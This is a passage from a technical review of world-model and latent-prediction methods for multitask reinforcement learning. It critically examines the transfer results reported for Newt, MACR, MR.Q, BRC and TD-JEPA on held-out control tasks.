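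Good transfer also did not require good performance in training. With the same total of 100 million steps, 200 single-task agents averaged 0.65 on the training tasks, compared with 0.44 for Newt. The difference was smallest in ManiSkill3, a set of mostly robot-arm tasks (0.77 against Newt's 0.69), and largest in Box2D, which has only two environments, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander (0.87 against 0.33). Hansen and colleagues suspect that Newt did poorly in domains such as Box2D and Atari because the training set contained few similar tasks. However, the single-task agents had 200 separate networks, and TD-MPC2 normally makes one training update per step, whereas Newt made 0.075, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing one network across tasks.

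Newt's ablations tested network and batch size, language instructions, the uses of demonstrations, and planning, but again none removed latent prediction. All were run on the training tasks, where Newt did worse in most domains without planning. Planning may not explain why such agents transfer, however. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that MR.Q, which has similar predictive losses but no planner, outscored Newt on 28 held-out tasks.

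Another experiment tested the world model more directly by having Newt carry out long plans without observing the results of its actions. Newt kept an average of 60% of its normal score on four tasks with 24-step plans, and 24% on four others with 48-step plans. It kept 83% on RoboDesk's Push Green task with a 24-step plan, but 25% on Walker Walk with a 48-step plan. Training had covered only three-step predictions, so the model had learned to make usable predictions well beyond that range in at least some tasks.

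### Instructions for unseen tasks

An agent that learns an embedding for each task has no way to represent a task it has never seen, so Newt uses language instructions instead. Each instruction describes the body and then the objective, for example a "2D walker with 6 controllable joints across 2 legs" that should run forward as fast as possible. CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text, turns the instruction into 512 numbers, which replace TD-MPC2's task embedding in all of Newt's networks. CLIP's weights stay fixed.

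On the training tasks, instructions raised Newt's average score from 0.371 to 0.438 and worked as well as giving each task an index. The benefit was greatest where observations alone do not reveal the task, as in RoboDesk.

Instructions were less reliable on new tasks. Hansen and colleagues tested Newt on ten unseen manipulation tasks, first with instructions that correctly named the new object, then with the object's name replaced by "cube".

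| Unseen tasks | Correct object name | "Cube" |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Picking up and placing | 10.5% | 0% |

In the six pushing tasks, Newt could push the new objects, but the unfamiliar word in the instruction prevented it from doing so. The picking tasks showed the reverse, so replacing new words with familiar ones does not always help. Because the instruction enters the encoder as well as the policy, an unfamiliar word can also change the latent of a familiar scene. Newt's zero-shot score of 0.192 therefore depends partly on how it handles new instructions, and may understate what the networks could do with a better description of the task. Newt had little opportunity to learn how wording relates to behaviour, because it was trained on 200 tasks with one fixed instruction for each.

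### MACR: one embedding for dynamics, another for reward

An agent can also find a suitable embedding by trying out the new task. Shen, Zhang and colleagues developed this idea into MACR in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026). They took TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and trained them further on the ten held-out tasks from Hansen and colleagues (2023), this time all at once. The main experiments used a model with 5 million parameters.

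For each new task, MACR takes 500 random actions and records the results. It then runs the pretrained model on this recording with the embedding of each candidate training task and compares the errors:

$$e^{\text{dyn}} = \arg\min_{e}\, L_{\text{latent}}(e), \qquad e^{\text{ctrl}} = \arg\min_{e}\, \big[\,0.1\,L_{\text{reward}}(e) + 0.1\,L_{\text{value}}(e)\,\big]$$

The encoder and dynamics network start with the embedding that gives the lowest latent-prediction error. The reward, value and policy networks start with the one that gives the lowest reward and value error. Training can then change both embeddings.

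Latent prediction error thus serves as an imperfect measure of similarity between tasks. The task embedding also affects the encoder that produces the prediction target, so an embedding that makes all latents more alike would lower the error even if its task had little in common with the new one.

Shen and colleagues compared this split retrieval with simpler choices. These are the scores after training, out of 100, with standard deviations over three seeds:

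| Starting embeddings | 10 new tasks | 70 old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Split retrieval | 73.4 ± 6.9 | 43.5 ± 2.4 |
| One embedding, chosen by latent prediction | 70.6 ± 2.5 | 41.6 ± 2.6 |
| One embedding, chosen by reward and value | 65.8 ± 4.5 | 39.2 ± 1.3 |
| No retrieval | 67.4 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 2.3 |

This order is what one would expect if tasks share dynamics more than rewards, but the evidence is weak. Split retrieval beat no retrieval by 6.1 points on the new tasks, but with three seeds and deviations of this size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 21. Choosing by latent prediction beat choosing by reward and value by 4.8 points, with an interval from about −4 to 14. Both intervals treat the runs as independent. If the variants shared seeds, a seed-by-seed comparison might be more precise, but the paper gives only means and deviations for these scores.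 Establishing the ranking would take many more runs.

Retrieval alone also did little to solve the new tasks. Before any gradient update, MACR averaged 10.0 on them, with scores between 7.9 and 11.1 across the three seeds. This was better than the other methods compared, but most of MACR's final score came from further training.

### What the retrieved tasks have in common

The table shows the training tasks MACR selected alongside the pairings Hansen and colleagues made by hand. Where the selection differed across the three seeds, the table lists all the results.

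| New task | Chosen by hand | MACR: dynamics | MACR: reward and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | Walker Walk | Walker Walk Backwards | Walker Run Backwards |
| Cheetah Run | Cheetah Run Backwards | Cheetah Run Front | Cheetah Run Front |
| Hopper Hop | Hopper Stand | Hopper Stand | Hopper Hop Backwards |
| Pendulum Swingup | Pendulum Spin | Pendulum Spin | Pendulum Spin |
| Reacher Hard | Reacher Easy | Reacher Easy | Reacher Easy |
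| Bin Picking | Pick Place | Coffee Pull, Coffee Push | Stick Push, Button Press Wall, Handle Press |
| Box Close | Assembly | Pick Place Wall | Reach Wall, Button Press Topdown Wall, Faucet Open |
| Door Lock | Door Open | Basketball | Drawer Open, Window Close |
| Door Unlock | Door Open | Pick Out of Hole | Window Close, Button Press Topdown Wall |
| Hand Insert | Sweep Into | Coffee Push | Push Back |

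In the Control Suite experiments, MACR could only choose tasks from the same family with the same number of action signals. Walker Run therefore had to receive a Walker embedding, which doesn't show that dynamics transfer between tasks with the same body. Pendulum Swingup and Reacher Hard each had only one eligible task in the training set. The choices for Walker and Hopper are slightly more informative, because MACR picked the same kind of movement in the opposite direction for reward and control, but a different movement for dynamics.

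Meta-World gives a better test because MACR could choose among all 45 training tasks there. Its choice for dynamics was the same in all three seeds for four of the five new tasks, while its choice for reward and control was the same for only one. Similarity in dynamics was therefore easier to measure consistently from 500 random actions. Such actions show how the arm moves but seldom complete a task, so they may reveal little about what earns reward.

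Door Lock received its dynamics embedding from Basketball in every seed, although the hand-picked Door Open seems much closer, so the choice may not be meaningful even though it is consistent. If the arm rarely touched the lock during its random actions, the latent-prediction error would mostly reflect the arm's movement, which is much the same throughout Meta-World.

Shen and colleagues also tested a larger model, with 19 million parameters, with and without the restriction on candidates. Its score before training averaged 12.2 when the search covered all 70 tasks and 9.9 when it was limited to the family. The deviations were nearly 5 points over three recordings, so these scores show no clear effect of the restriction. They also do not show whether an unrestricted search would still choose a task with the same body.

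### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a pretrained agent has learned. The TD-MPC2 and Newt evaluations covered only the new task, so their results would not show this loss. Shen and colleagues measured it by retesting agents on the 70 old tasks after training them on the ten new ones. The table shows how much of the original average score each method kept.

| Method | Old-task score kept |
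|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35% ± 4 |
| Replay of old recordings | 42% ± 5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 86% ± 1 |
| MACR | 94% ± 4 |

Here the differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old tasks, prevented most of the forgetting, but the agent then learned little about the new tasks. This suggests that the pretrained networks had to change substantially to solve them, even though pretraining had included all five Control Suite bodies.

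MACR stores the four best recordings of each old task and trains every network to reproduce its original outputs on them, including the latents. Removing this training lowered the score on the old tasks from 43.5 to 17.1. The score on the new tasks changed from 73.4 to 68.7, which is within the noise, so preserving the old outputs did not noticeably interfere with new learning.

MACR also rewrites each weight matrix as a product of three matrices and trains only the middle one. The aim is to build new weights from directions that the model learned in pretraining. But because MACR keeps all the directions, training can still give a square layer any weights, and several of the model's layers are square. Even so, removing this step lowered the old-task score to 28.3. The step may help because MACR also freezes the remaining parameters of these networks, such as their biases, or because training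 follows a different path.

High retention shows that one set of weights can serve both old and new tasks, but not that the new tasks use the old representation. The new tasks have their own embeddings, so the encoder can map a familiar posture to its old latent in an old task and to quite a different latent in a new task.

These experiments also do not measure how much pretraining helped, because Shen and colleagues did not train a control agent from scratch. They tested one pretrained agent without latent prediction, a multitask version of the actor-critic algorithm SAC, and it made little progress on the new tasks. But that agent also lacked the world model and planner, and it used elastic weight consolidation, which held back TD-MPC2 too, so we can't attribute its poor results to the missing latent-prediction loss.

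Hopper Hop remained difficult even for MACR. The pretrained model was weak on the related tasks, scoring 0.47 out of 1 on Hopper Stand and 0.22 on Hopper Hop Backwards. This supports Hansen and colleagues' earlier suggestion that transfer suffers when an agent has not mastered the task it transfers from.

### Which parts of the model tasks share

There is a simple argument for why a world model should make additional tasks cheap. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, set it out for tasks with the same physics. Suppose that learning the dynamics takes $d_{\text{dyn}}$ samples and learning one reward takes $d_{\text{rew}}$. An agent that learns the dynamics once and then K rewards needs, per task,

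$$\frac{N}{K} = \frac{d_{\text{dyn}}}{K} + d_{\text{rew}}$$

which approaches $d_{\text{rew}}$ as the number of tasks grows. An agent that shares nothing pays $d_{\text{dyn}} + d_{\text{rew}}$ every time. The argument exaggerates the contrast with agents that have no world model, because it assumes that they share no knowledge between tasks. As Lyle and Rowland showed, ordinary value learning also picks up some of the dynamics. It also assumes that the data from one task cover the states that matter in the next.

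Liu and colleagues tested the idea with EZ-M, a multitask version of EfficientZero that includes latent prediction. They trained agents on one, four or nine tasks at a time from HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for one simulated humanoid. The average score on eight of the tasks rose as agents trained on more tasks together. All eight were training tasks, so this shows that joint training helped the agents learn those tasks, but not that the agents could transfer to a new one.

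To see where the sharing took place, the researchers compared the weight updates for different tasks. If the updates for two tasks point in similar directions, training on one should help the other. Updates for walking were more similar to those for running than to those for crawling in the dynamics network, the reward network and the part that predicts value and policy. The walking and running updates were also more similar in each of these parts than in the networks of BRC, a much larger agent without a world model.

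The low similarity between walking and crawling conflicts with the simplest version of the argument, in which tasks with the same body and physics should train the dynamics network towards the same solution. The two tasks may train the network on different parts of the same dynamics, because a walking humanoid and a crawling one pass through different postures and touch the ground in different ways. If so, a held-out task would benefit most when its solution passes through states the network has already been trained on. We would also expect this because latent prediction depends on the policy.

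EZ-M's ablations suggest the same thing. Its task embeddings were particularly important in the dynamics and reward networks. A dynamics network that had learned one set of physical laws for all tasks should depend little on the task embedding. HumanoidBench tasks contain different obstacles, such as stairs and hurdles, and the embedding may indicate which ones are present. It may also let the network learn separate predictions for each task, in which case less of the model would transfer to a new task.

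## MR.Q trained on 200 tasks and tested on 28 others

TD-MPC2 and Newt plan with their world models, so pretraining may help them on a new task through the planner as well as the encoder. MR.Q trains an encoder by latent prediction and passes the latents to an ordinary actor and critics, without a planner. In 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues pretrained MR.Q and Newt on 200 tasks and fine-tuned both on 28 others. They found that MR.Q scored higher and concluded that its representations transfer better. The experiment shows that an agent can do well on held-out tasks without planning. It doesn't show how much latent prediction contributes, because both agents use it and MR.Q may have scored higher only because it learns faster.

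### How MR.Q works

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents MR.Q, a single algorithm designed for many kinds of task, from simulated robots to Atari games. The name is short for "model-based representations for Q-learning".

The encoder f turns the observation into a latent $z_t$. A second network, h, combines this latent with the action into a joint latent $u_t$. A single linear layer, M, then makes three predictions from $u_t$:

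$$u_t = h(z_t, a_t), \qquad (\hat z_{t+1},\ \hat r_t,\ \hat d_t) = M u_t$$

These are the next latent, the reward, and whether the episode ends at this step. MR.Q trains on recorded sequences and predicts five steps ahead, with each later prediction building on the one before, as in TD-MPC2. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \Big( \big\|\hat z_{t+k+1} - \bar f(o_{t+k+1})\big\|^2 + 0.1\,\ell^{\text{reward}}_{t+k} + 0.1\,\ell^{\text{end}}_{t+k} \Big)$$

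where $\bar f$ is an older copy of the encoder, held fixed as the target.

The actor and critics follow TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The actor chooses an action from $z_t$, and two critics estimate its value from $u_t$. Training uses the lower of the two estimates as its target, because a single critic tends to overestimate. When MR.Q acts, it encodes the observation and takes the action the actor outputs. It uses the linear layer only in training.

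In the original MR.Q design, the encoder learns only from the three predictions, not from the critics' errors. In SPR, TD-MPC2 and Newt, the value loss also trains the encoder. Obando-Ceron and colleagues write MR.Q's objective as a single sum of the value loss and the predictive losses, so it is unclear whether their encoder also learns from the value loss.

The predictions of reward and next latent match the two conditions that Ni and colleagues showed to be sufficient for optimal values on the training task. The linear layer adds something to this. Suppose that the expected reward is $w^\top u$ and that, under a fixed policy, the expected next joint latent is $Bu$ for some matrix B. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

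$$Q = w^\top u + \gamma\, w^\top B u + \gamma^2 w^\top B^2 u + \dots = w^\top (I - \gamma B)^{-1} u$$

so the value is also linear in u. If a held-out task has the same dynamics and a reward that is linear in u, its values under that policy are linear in u too, and the critics have little left to learn. This is an idealisation, because MR.Q predicts the next state's latent and not the next joint latent, which also depends on the actor's next action. But it gives a reason to expect some transfer to new rewards.

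Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much the predictions help on single tasks by training the same encoder together with the critics, on the value loss alone. Normalised scores fell by 0.56 on Gym's locomotion tasks, by 0.78 on Atari, and on the DeepMind Control Suite by 0.19 with numerical states and 0.07 with images. The benchmarks use different scales, so the drops are not comparable across benchmarks. This is good evidence that the three predictions together help an agent learn the task it trains on, but the test did not separate the effect of predicting latents from that of predicting rewards.

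### Training on many tasks at once

Obando-Ceron and colleagues applied MR.Q to MMBench, the multitask benchmark on which Hansen and colleagues trained Newt. As in Newt, the encoder receives each task's language instruction along with the observation. Early termination is switched off in several of the domains, so there the encoder can learn little from predicting the end of an episode and learns mainly from predicting rewards and latents.

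Most runs lasted 10 million steps, a tenth of Newt's original budget. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains. In five domains with image input, both agents received features from a frozen, pretrained image network, and MR.Q learned faster and finished with higher scores.

When one agent trained on all 200 tasks, MR.Q's lead over Newt was largest early on. After 2 million steps, MR.Q's average score was 0.11 and Newt's was 0.08. MR.Q then kept a lead of 5–8%, and the two ended at similar scores.

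The number of training updates may affect the comparison. MR.Q improved steadily with more updates per step of experience, while Newt gained less. Hansen and colleagues also designed Newt for runs ten times as long and gave it demonstrations of every task. Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not mention using demonstrations. A short run may therefore put Newt at a disadvantage unrelated to its encoder.

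### The held-out test

For the transfer test, Obando-Ceron and colleagues took a checkpoint of each agent after 10 million steps on the 200 tasks. They then fine-tuned it separately on each of 28 held-out tasks for 200,000 steps. These are the average normalised scores:

| Steps on the held-out task | MR.Q | Newt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
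| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The 28 test tasks come from several domains, so they are new in different ways. Some may differ from a training task only in the reward, while others may involve new objects or a new body. An average score over all 28 does not show which kind of change MR.Q handled better.

MR.Q outscored Newt on 17 of the 28 tasks. If each agent were equally likely to win each task, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.34). MR.Q would have needed to win 20 tasks for p to fall below 0.05. The test ignores the size of each win, so it can miss a real difference in averages. But a difference of 0.07 adds up to about two points over 28 tasks, which could come from just two tasks that MR.Q solved completely and Newt did not solve at all.

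The comparison is also uncertain because all of each agent's fine-tuning runs apparently started from the same multitask checkpoint. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds shows how much that stage varies, but a second pretraining run might have produced a better or worse checkpoint. The results therefore cannot show whether an agent did better because of its algorithm or because of a lucky pretraining run.

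### A faster learner or better transfer?

Latent prediction alone cannot explain MR.Q's lead, because Newt also predicts future latents. MR.Q predicts five steps ahead and Newt three, and MR.Q takes its targets from an older copy of the encoder, while Newt uses the current one. The agents also differ in their critics, their predictors and how they choose actions. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

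The most obvious alternative explanation is that the agents learn new tasks quickly. Pretraining used ten million steps across 200 tasks, an average of 50,000 per task, and each agent then trained for 200,000 steps on every held-out task. In the Control Suite, where MMBench episodes last 500 steps, this is about 100 episodes of pretraining per task and 400 of fine-tuning. Much of the final score could therefore come from ordinary learning on the new task.

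MR.Q reached a score of 0.55 after 100,000 steps, and Newt needed 200,000 steps to reach the same score. This difference could appear even if MR.Q's pretraining didn't help, because MR.Q might learn twice as fast as Newt from random weights.

From-scratch controls would remove the ambiguity. Let S be an agent's score on the held-out tasks without pretraining, and T the amount that pretraining adds. The measured difference is then

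$$0.07 = (S_{\text{MR.Q}} - S_{\text{Newt}}) + (T_{\text{MR.Q}} - T_{\text{Newt}})$$

and the experiment gives only the sum. If MR.Q would lead by 0.07 from scratch, the two agents gained equally from pretraining. If it would lead by 0.10, Newt gained more, and the conclusion about transfer would be reversed. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report no from-scratch runs on these tasks.

In the original evaluation of Newt, Hansen and colleagues did run such a control, which scored 0.480 after 100,000 steps. In the newer test, the pretrained Newt reached 0.48 after the same number of steps. The match may be a coincidence, since the task sets differ. But it could also mean that 10 million steps of pretraining gave Newt very little, in which case the test compared two agents that were both learning nearly from scratch.

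The zero-shot gap existed before fine-tuning began, so faster fine-tuning cannot explain it. MR.Q may have learned more from its 50,000 steps per task, and so acquired better general behaviors, such as keeping a body upright. Planning may also have hurt Newt's performance. Hansen and colleagues noticed that when Newt switched from demonstrations to its own experience, planning at first worked worse than following the policy network directly, because the value estimates were still inaccurate. Value estimates for an unseen task are probably inaccurate too, so a planner that relies on them could do worse than MR.Q's actor even if Newt's encoder were just as good.

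### Removing the encoder

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested what the learned representation contributes by comparing MR.Q with plain TD3, which has no encoder. TD3's actor receives the observation joined to the 512 numbers that represent the instruction, and its critics receive the same input plus the action. MR.Q did better than TD3 on training tasks from three MMBench domains and about equally well on those from a fourth.

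The encoder-free agent, which has no latents or world model, also matched or beat Newt in all four. TD3 and its settings were therefore enough to equal Newt on these tasks without latent prediction. MR.Q's lead over Newt on the held-out tasks might also come largely from the TD3 part of the agent, but this is untested because the researchers did not fine-tune the encoder-free agent on those tasks.

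The comparison between MR.Q and TD3 cannot measure the effect of latent prediction either. Removing the encoder removes all three predictions, several network layers that the actor and critics share, and the joint latent that combines state and action. A deeper network can help even when no predictive loss trains it, especially if it must infer the agent's task from an instruction. The single-task experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues comes closer to isolating latent prediction because it keeps the encoder, but it also removes reward prediction.

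These ablations also used far more experience per task than the transfer test. The extended Control Suite domain had 12 tasks in this experiment, so 10 million steps gave each task about 830,000, more than 16 times as many as when 200 tasks shared the same total.

### Rank, dormant neurons and separated tasks

Obando-Ceron and colleagues also examined the latents themselves. Principal component analysis takes a collection of latents and finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance is a measure of how many dimensions the latents effectively use:

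$$d_{95} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i \ge 0.95 \sum_i v_i \Big\}$$

where $v_i$ is the variance along the i-th direction. For MR.Q this number was 89 on the extended Control Suite and 66 on MuJoCo, a set of six locomotion tasks. Without the encoder it was 21 and 15. A related measure, the effective rank, which counts how many singular values are needed to account for nearly all of their sum, was also much lower without the encoder.

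The researchers describe the lower numbers as a collapse, which may be the wrong word because the encoder-free agent has no latents. They compare MR.Q's 512-dimensional latent with that agent's input, the observation plus the instruction. If they measured the input, the low numbers are weak evidence about training. The twelve tasks in the extended Control Suite have only twelve different instructions, and twelve points span at most 11 directions once their average is subtracted. The 512 numbers that encode the instruction can therefore add at most 11 to the count there, and at most 5 on MuJoCo.

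A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean more information. Suppose an observation is a single angle θ, spread evenly around the circle, and an encoder outputs cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 10θ and sin 10θ. These 20 outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so 19 directions are needed to cover 95% of the variance, but together they contain only the information in the one angle. The expansion can still help a critic fit complicated functions of θ with a simple combination of the outputs, and the higher counts for MR.Q may reflect this kind of advantage. But an encoder trained on value alone, or even one with random weights, might produce a similar expansion, and the comparison included neither.

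Dormant neurons are units whose output stays close to zero relative to the rest of their layer, whatever the input. A network with many of them has less capacity to learn. MR.Q had fewer dormant neurons than the encoder-free agent, especially in the critics, and its value loss was lower. This could matter for fine-tuning, since a critic with many dormant neurons may adapt slowly to a new reward, similar to the capacity loss Lyle described. However, this comparison was with the encoder-free agent on training tasks, so it does not show that MR.Q had fewer dormant neurons than Newt when the held-out test began.

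In two-dimensional plots of the latents, MR.Q's observations formed clearer groups by task than the encoder-free agent's did. Obando-Ceron and colleagues read this as a sign of structured representations, but it is at best ambiguous evidence of transfer. The encoder receives the instruction and can separate the tasks by passing it on, so an agent that had learned 12 unrelated solutions could still produce 12 perfectly separate groups. Shared structure would make the groups for related tasks overlap, because a walker leaning forward at a certain speed would have a similar latent whether its task is to walk or to run.

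The bound by Garcin and colleagues suggests the same, although it concerns levels of a game rather than tasks. The more information a latent contains about which training level the agent is in, the larger the gap between training and test performance can be. However, tasks that lie far apart in the plots could still share features, because the plots show only the two directions with the most variance. The other directions could represent speed or height in the same way across tasks.

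### The case for better representations

Together, these measurements support the claim that MR.Q's representations caused its better transfer more strongly than any one of them does alone. By the end of pretraining, MR.Q and Newt had similar average scores on the 200 training tasks, yet MR.Q started ahead on the held-out ones. If MR.Q's only advantage were that it learned the training tasks faster, we would expect most of that advantage to disappear once Newt caught up. The agents therefore seem to have differed in some way that the training scores do not capture, and the representation is a natural candidate.

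Predictive losses also helped PPO, a quite different agent that learns only from fresh experience. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained PPO with and without these losses on HalfCheetah and Humanoid separately, using networks of four sizes. PPO did better with the losses at every size. Without them, larger networks brought little or no benefit, and on HalfCheetah some did worse than smaller ones. Planning and interference between tasks cannot explain this result, because PPO does not plan and each agent was trained on only one task.

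MR.Q's encoder might transfer better than Newt's, even though both predict latents, because the value loss may not train it. Values depend on the policy, which keeps changing during training and must change again for a new task. If MR.Q's encoder gets no gradient from the value loss, it learns only about immediate rewards and the next few steps, which depend less on how the agent will behave later. Newt's encoder is also trained on the value loss, so it may become more specialised in the training tasks. On this view, MR.Q's encoder transfers better because no other loss competes with the predictive ones. An experiment could test this by backpropagating the critics' errors into MR.Q's encoder and measuring transfer again.

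All of this makes the researchers' explanation a reasonable hypothesis. But the PPO result and the ablations show that predictive losses help agents learn their training tasks, and a better learner will usually do better on a held-out task too, with or without transfer. No run on the held-out tasks left out latent prediction, so the evidence for its effect there is indirect.

The ranking on one benchmark also can't settle which design is better in general. In their single-task experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues found "a striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks", referring to algorithms rather than trained networks. Methods that did best on one benchmark often did much worse on another, even when both used the same physics simulator.

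### BRC: transfer without latent prediction

Pretraining can help on new control tasks even when no part of the agent predicts latents. One example is BRC, which Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. BRC has no world model, and Liu and colleagues later compared it with EZ-M. It adds three things to a standard actor-critic algorithm.

The first is a large critic, with about 256 million parameters in the standard version, built from layers that keep their outputs within a steady range. The second is a different value loss, for which the critic assigns probabilities to 101 possible returns between −10 and 10 instead of estimating a single number. BRC also rescales each task's rewards by the largest return it has seen in that task. Otherwise, a task with returns in the hundreds would produce much larger errors than a task with returns below 1, and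 would dominate training. The third is an embedding of 32 numbers for each task, which BRC learns through the value loss.

The researchers trained agents with every combination of the three parts on nine humanoid locomotion tasks. They then averaged each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. The large critic accounted for 62% of the improvement.

For the main transfer test, Nauman and colleagues held out 15 tasks, five from Meta-World and ten from HumanoidBench. They deliberately chose hard tasks, including running, hurdles, opening a door and lifting weights. Each task used the same robot as in pretraining, but a new reward and often new objects. Over the first 500,000 steps on the new tasks, pretrained BRC agents learned faster than those trained from scratch. Both used the same architecture and algorithm, so a general difference in learning speed cannot explain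 the gain.

A second control started with random weights but received the recorded experience from pretraining, and it also learned more slowly than the pretrained agent. So the benefit came from the trained weights and not just from the old data, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the critic's weights from that of the actor's.

BRC agents pretrained on six humanoid tasks transferred better to running, hurdles and a maze than agents pretrained on three, and larger critics transferred better than smaller ones. Each pretraining task added a million steps, so the agents with six tasks also had twice as much experience, and the variety of tasks may not be the only cause of the improvement.

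In the most striking result, Nauman and colleagues took an agent that had learned to manipulate 85 objects with a simulated hand, froze all its networks, and gave it 29 new objects. The agent used 300 steps of experience to choose the best of its existing task embeddings, and succeeded in over 90% of attempts. This is transfer without gradient updates, but the new tasks were only mildly different from the old ones. The hand and the type of goal stayed the same, and for most of the new objects, most of the old embeddings worked. The policy had apparently learned a way of handling objects that depends little on their shape.

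BRC trained its task embeddings with only the value loss, yet they grouped tasks by body, as TD-MPC2's did. This agrees with Lyle and Rowland's finding that value learning captures some of the dynamics by itself. It also weakens the case for crediting MR.Q's transfer to latent prediction, because a well-designed critic trained on many tasks may be enough to produce a useful starting point.

Still, BRC's results do not show that latent prediction is useless. Nobody has compared BRC and MR.Q on the same held-out tasks, and BRC's critic is far larger than all of Newt's networks together. A smaller agent may need predictive losses to learn what BRC learns because of its size. A comparison on 80 tasks, where agents learned only from fixed recordings, hints at this: BRC scored slightly below TD-MPC2, which predicts latents, although TD-MPC2 also plans.

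The results may also depend on how similar the tasks are. Nauman and colleagues report that tasks with the same body usually helped one another, but in suites that mix bodies, tasks did so only sometimes. MMBench mixes many bodies with arcade and Atari games, so we can't predict from BRC's success with humanoids and robot arms how it would do after training on those 200 tasks.

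## Unseen rewards without further training: TD-JEPA

BRC, MR.Q and Newt all learned from rewards during pretraining, so reward-based learning may explain much of their transfer. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent pretrains without rewards on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It then receives a reward function and has to act well without further training or planning. Papers often call such an agent a behavioural foundation model.

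*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a zero-shot method built on latent prediction. The method matched or beat the established methods on most benchmarks, with its clearest lead when it learned from images. This is some of the most direct evidence that latent prediction can prepare an agent for unseen rewards, although only in environments the agent already knows.

### From features to values

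Suppose an encoder ψ turns each state into a list of numbers, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s) = \psi(s)^\top z$$

The weight vector z describes the task. The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted sum of the features it will encounter after taking action a in state s:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_1) + \gamma\,\psi(s_2) + \gamma^2 \psi(s_3) + \dots\big]$$

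The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the discounted sum of rewards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2) + \dots\big] = F^\pi(s,a)^\top z$$

An agent that knows a policy's successor features can therefore compute its value for any such reward with one multiplication per feature.

For example, suppose a walking robot has two features, its forward speed and its uprightness (1 if standing, 0 if fallen). The agent receives three states labelled with their rewards:

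| Speed | Uprightness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

Regressing reward on the features gives z = (2, 1), which fits all three exactly. With γ = 0.9, suppose careful walking has successor features (5, 9) from the current state, and reckless sprinting has (8, 2). Their values are 2 × 5 + 9 = 19 and 2 × 8 + 2 = 18, so the agent should walk. For another task that rewards only speed, z = (1, 0) gives values of 5 and 8, so the agent should sprint, and neither task requires new learning.

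Two policies would not be enough for most tasks, so zero-shot methods train a whole family, with one policy $\pi_z$ for each weight vector z. During pretraining they sample many such vectors and train $\pi_z$ to choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, where F(s, a, z) holds the successor features of $\pi_z$ itself. At test time, the agent computes the weights for the new reward by least squares,

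$$z_r = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi\psi^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\psi\, r\big]$$

and follows the matching policy. As *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains, least squares recovers the reward exactly if it lies in the span of the features, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals it. The policy is then optimal, provided that pretraining has learned the successor features and policies perfectly.

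Transfer to unseen rewards therefore depends on which features the agent learns. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes the methods in this family by the features they learn.

### How TD-JEPA works

Predicting latents far into the future produces successor features. Suppose a model predicts the features of a state sampled at random from a policy's future, with nearer states more likely according to the discount factor. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of these features, which equals the successor features up to a constant factor.

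Training on such futures directly would require running every policy in the environment. TD-JEPA instead uses temporal-difference learning, in which an estimate at one step learns from the estimate at the next, as a critic's does. Its loss is

$$L = \Big\| T(\phi(s), a, z) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\psi(s') + \gamma\, T(\phi(s'), a', z)\big) \Big\|^2$$

where T is the predictor, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that $\pi_z$ would take there. If the robot's speed in the next state is 1, and T predicts a discounted total of 6 from there on, the target for speed is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Only a′ has to come from the policy, so the recorded transitions can come from any behaviour.

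TD-JEPA has two encoders. The state encoder φ outputs 256 numbers, which the predictor and usually the policies take as input. The task encoder ψ outputs the 50 features used to describe rewards. Bagatella and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs its joint positions and velocities to move through a building, while its tasks may depend on the building's layout.

Each training update has five steps:

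1. Sample recorded transitions and a weight vector z for each. About half of these vectors are the features of random states in the data, and the rest are random directions.
2. Train φ and its predictor to predict the long-run features that ψ outputs.
3. Train ψ and a second predictor to predict the long-run latents that φ outputs.
4. Penalise both encoders for giving different states similar latents, as a safeguard against collapse.
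5. Train the policy towards actions for which $T(\phi(s), a, z)^\top z$ is high.

The prediction targets come from slowly updated copies of the networks. Gradients from the policy's loss don't reach the encoders, so the encoders learn only from latent prediction and the penalty.

### What the theory guarantees

In an environment with n states, the successor measure of a policy is an n-by-n matrix M. It gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state from each starting state, and multiplying it by a reward vector gives the policy's values. TD-JEPA approximates this matrix as

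$$M^{\pi_z} \approx \phi\, T_z\, \psi^\top$$

where φ and ψ are tables with one row per state. Only the small matrix $T_z$ depends on the policy. The approximation has low rank, because all information about the future passes through a few latent dimensions.

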